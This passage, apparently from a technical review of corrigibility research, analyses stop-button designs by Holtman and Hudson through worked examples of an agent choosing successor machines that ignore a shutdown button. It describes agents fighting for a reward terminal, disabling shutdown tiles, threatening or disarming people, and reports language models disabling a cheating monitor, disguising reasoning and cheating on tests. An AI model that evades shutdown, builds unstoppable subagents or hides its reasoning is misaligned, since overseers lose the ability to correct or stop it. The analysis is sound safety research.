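The third machine's value is 35 because, after a press, the correction gives the agent the reward an R_N agent could expect in the current world, with the button down. In that world the machine has already switched to electric cars, so the second step is worth 10 instead of 20, and the average is 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 35. Wentworth is therefore right that, with the correction alone, the agent strictly prefers the machine that ignores the button. The simulation's result is also correct, but it applies to a different successor, a subagent that waits for a command from the main agent. An R_N agent would never give that command, so making the subagent able to receive it does not reduce the expected reward.

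If Wentworth's two machines are the only options, the penalty changes the agent's choice to the one that watches the button. The penalty applies twice to the first machine, because an R_S agent left with it could expect −40 before the first step and −20 before the second. It applies 1.5 times on average to the machine that watches the button, because an R_S agent couldn't make that machine switch before a press.

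However, the penalty depends only on whether an R_S agent could do tolerably well overall. Suppose the agent also runs a plant that can make 50 electric cars per step. Even with the first machine running, an R_S agent could then expect 50 − 20 = 30 in the second step. That is above the threshold, so no penalty applies, and the agent again prefers the machine that ignores the button, by 5. Holtman also points out that a subagent making petrol engines triggers no penalty, because R_S counts only finished cars. For such cases he relies on his expectation that capable agents will want to keep control of whatever they build.

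Wentworth also suspected a mistake in the proof that the agent has a reason to preserve R_S. The proof looks sound to the extent that it concerns the agent's own reward function. Suppose the agent controls production directly and alters its R_S so that it will keep making petrol cars after a press. The correction still subtracts the 10 that an unaltered agent would have earned, so after a press the total is

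−20 + V(R_N, x) − 10 = V(R_N, x) − 30,

and the agent loses 30 by the change. If an unstoppable machine makes the same cars, even an unaltered R_S agent could expect only −20, and the total is

−20 + V(R_N, x) − (−20) = V(R_N, x).

The harm cancels out. The agent is therefore careful with its own goal and careless about what it leaves running in the world.

Wentworth's last complaint is that the model assumes the agent observes everything at every step, and that its many steps and recursive definitions make failures harder to see. Full observation is unrealistic, but assuming it doesn't hide this failure, since the agent in the factory sees everything and still prefers the wrong machine. The second part of the complaint is stronger, because the problem is much easier to see with two steps than with 25.

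### Planning in an edited model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) replaces the correction with a change to the model the agent plans with. It uses two causal diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. In the learning world, the agent acts and gathers observations. The planning world is built from what the agent has learned, except where the designer has altered the graph. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

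For a stop button, the designer leaves out of the planning world the mechanism by which a press stops the agent. People there may press the button, but the agent carries on, so it gains nothing directly by protecting itself from a press. In the real world, a separate rule checks the button and, once it is pressed, replaces every later action with doing nothing. The same rule stops the agent after a time limit or when its planned score exceeds a cap. The cap is meant to detect a sudden growth in the agent's power.

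A second design lets people replace the reward function through a terminal, as often as they like. Without an edit to its causal diagram, such an agent could make ten paperclips or type in a reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman redraws the arrows into future rewards so that they start from the present terminal signal instead of future ones. The agent then scores its whole plan by the current reward function. When people enter a new one, the agent uses it for its next plan. This handles repeated requests without a separate term for each possible time.

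Some incentives to block the button remain even when the agent plans in a world without the shutdown mechanism. An agent that wants paperclips might plan to threaten people until they help, and threats work better if it has first blocked the button. People in the planning world can also react to the missing mechanism. In one simulation, they attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work.

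The edit doesn't solve the problem of successors. In the factory's planning world, a press no longer stops the agent, but it still makes the third machine switch to electric cars, so the scores are again 40 and 35. Holtman reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a subagent is unlikely to contain the stopping mechanisms because adding them would not help to maximise R. He calls the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved. The cap on the planned score helps only if the agent and its subagent together exceed it before the subagent starts running. After that, the cap stops only the main agent. Holtman conceded most of Wentworth's objection three years before Wentworth made it.

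### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, begins by giving the agent permission to disobey. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update sent during the action and one that accepts it. An update is any change to the agent's goal that arrives through a channel its designers have designated, and shutdown is one example. Refusing is free, so the agent has no reason to spend anything on preventing updates in other ways. The agent is then paid as though it had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

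reward for action a = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts,

reward for action a = Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses.

Q is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking the action and refusing updates. The agent maximises only its next reward, so all planning ahead happens in the calculation of Q.

In the off-switch gridworld, an agent that may refuse shutdown takes the direct route, which is worth 42 without an interruption, instead of the detour via the disabling button, which is worth 38. With δ = 1, the direct route is worth 43 if the agent accepts shutdown and 42 if it refuses, while the detour is worth 39 if it accepts and 38 if it refuses. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

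Hudson defines three properties of a goal:

- It is corrigible if the best actions would stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive updates sent through designated channels.
- It is interruptible if, in addition, the possibility that an update cuts an action short never changes the best actions.
- It is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create other agents only if their goals are recursively corrigible too.

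He proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible and interruptible, unless the goal includes its own survival as an end in itself. Until the first update request, the agent performs as well on the original goal as an agent pursuing that goal directly. No other corrigible goal does better by that standard when persistence through updates is guaranteed.

A goal can meet the definition of corrigible without making the agent obedient. Obedience comes from the bonus for accepting requests. If the bonus went to refusing instead, the best actions would still not depend on whether the goal survived updates, so the goal would count as corrigible even though the agent would refuse every request.

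The transformation alone does not solve the factory's problem. Refusing an update protects only the agent's own goal, so a machine that watches the button still switches to electric cars. Q is therefore 35 for that machine and 40 for the one that ignores the button. The recursive version lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it, which brings Q to 40 for both machines. It then subtracts a penalty, larger than the range of Q, from the value of any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. With a penalty of 50, the machine that ignores the button scores −10 and the one that watches it scores 40.

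This requires a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson assumes the list is given and leaves a full definition to others. He suggests that in the short term it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Our agent could instead buy the machine from a supplier. If buying isn't on the list, the machine scores 40 without a penalty, and the agent will choose it whenever watching the button would lower its score even slightly.

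### What the experiments measured

In the first of Hudson's gridworlds, the agent had to cross two tiles that each shut it down 90% of the time, and only one of them was a designated channel. Each tile had a button that disabled it, and the right behaviour was to disable only the undesignated one. When both tiles were active, agents trained with the transformation accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum of 90%. An ordinary agent did so in 6%, and one with a large reward for shutting down in 9%. Agents that could not refuse a request often prevented it instead, as the chatbot would. They never shut down on the designated tile, and in 62.5% of runs they disabled it first.

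In the second gridworld, picking certain fruit triggered an update to the agent's goal. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted about 5%. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so nearly as often when fruit was plentiful (96%) but less often when it was scarce (74%).

In the third experiment, three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) each received 64 coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The models were warned that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as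 the original goal required. But the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop in disabling shows mainly that they followed an instruction. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting because the prompt didn't forbid disguise. None of the three experiments let an agent create another one, so the recursive version remains untested.

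### What the agent knows about itself and the signal

| Model | The agent itself | The signal |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Its utility function lies outside the world, where nothing can change it | It observes whether the button has been pressed |
| Holtman's correction | Its reward function is in the world, the rest of its reasoning is not | It reads the button from a fully observed state |
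| Holtman's edited model | Its plans use no learned model of its own decisions | A separate rule reads the button, and the plan ignores the effect |
| Hudson | It may know that it exists, and can observe its own goal | It can tell which channels are designated, and can refuse at no cost |

Hudson's treatment of self-knowledge differs less from Holtman's than Hudson suggests. He presents self-knowledge as an advantage over earlier work, including one of Holtman's later papers, which he says has trouble with agents that are part of their own world. But Holtman had already put the reward function in the world, though he had to assume that physics doesn't depend on it. To prove that the transformation doesn't reduce performance, Hudson must similarly assume that the same action has the same outcome whatever goal the agent holds. In practice, he expects people to cooperate more readily with a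 corrigible agent, which would help it.

Free refusal is a stronger assumption. People who saw the agent refuse a shutdown request would probably try something more forceful, as they might when the button fails in Taylor's design with the three-sided die. Q predicts what happens after a refusal, so it would include their reaction. The transformed agent could therefore have a reason to disarm people beforehand, even though it would have accepted the request.
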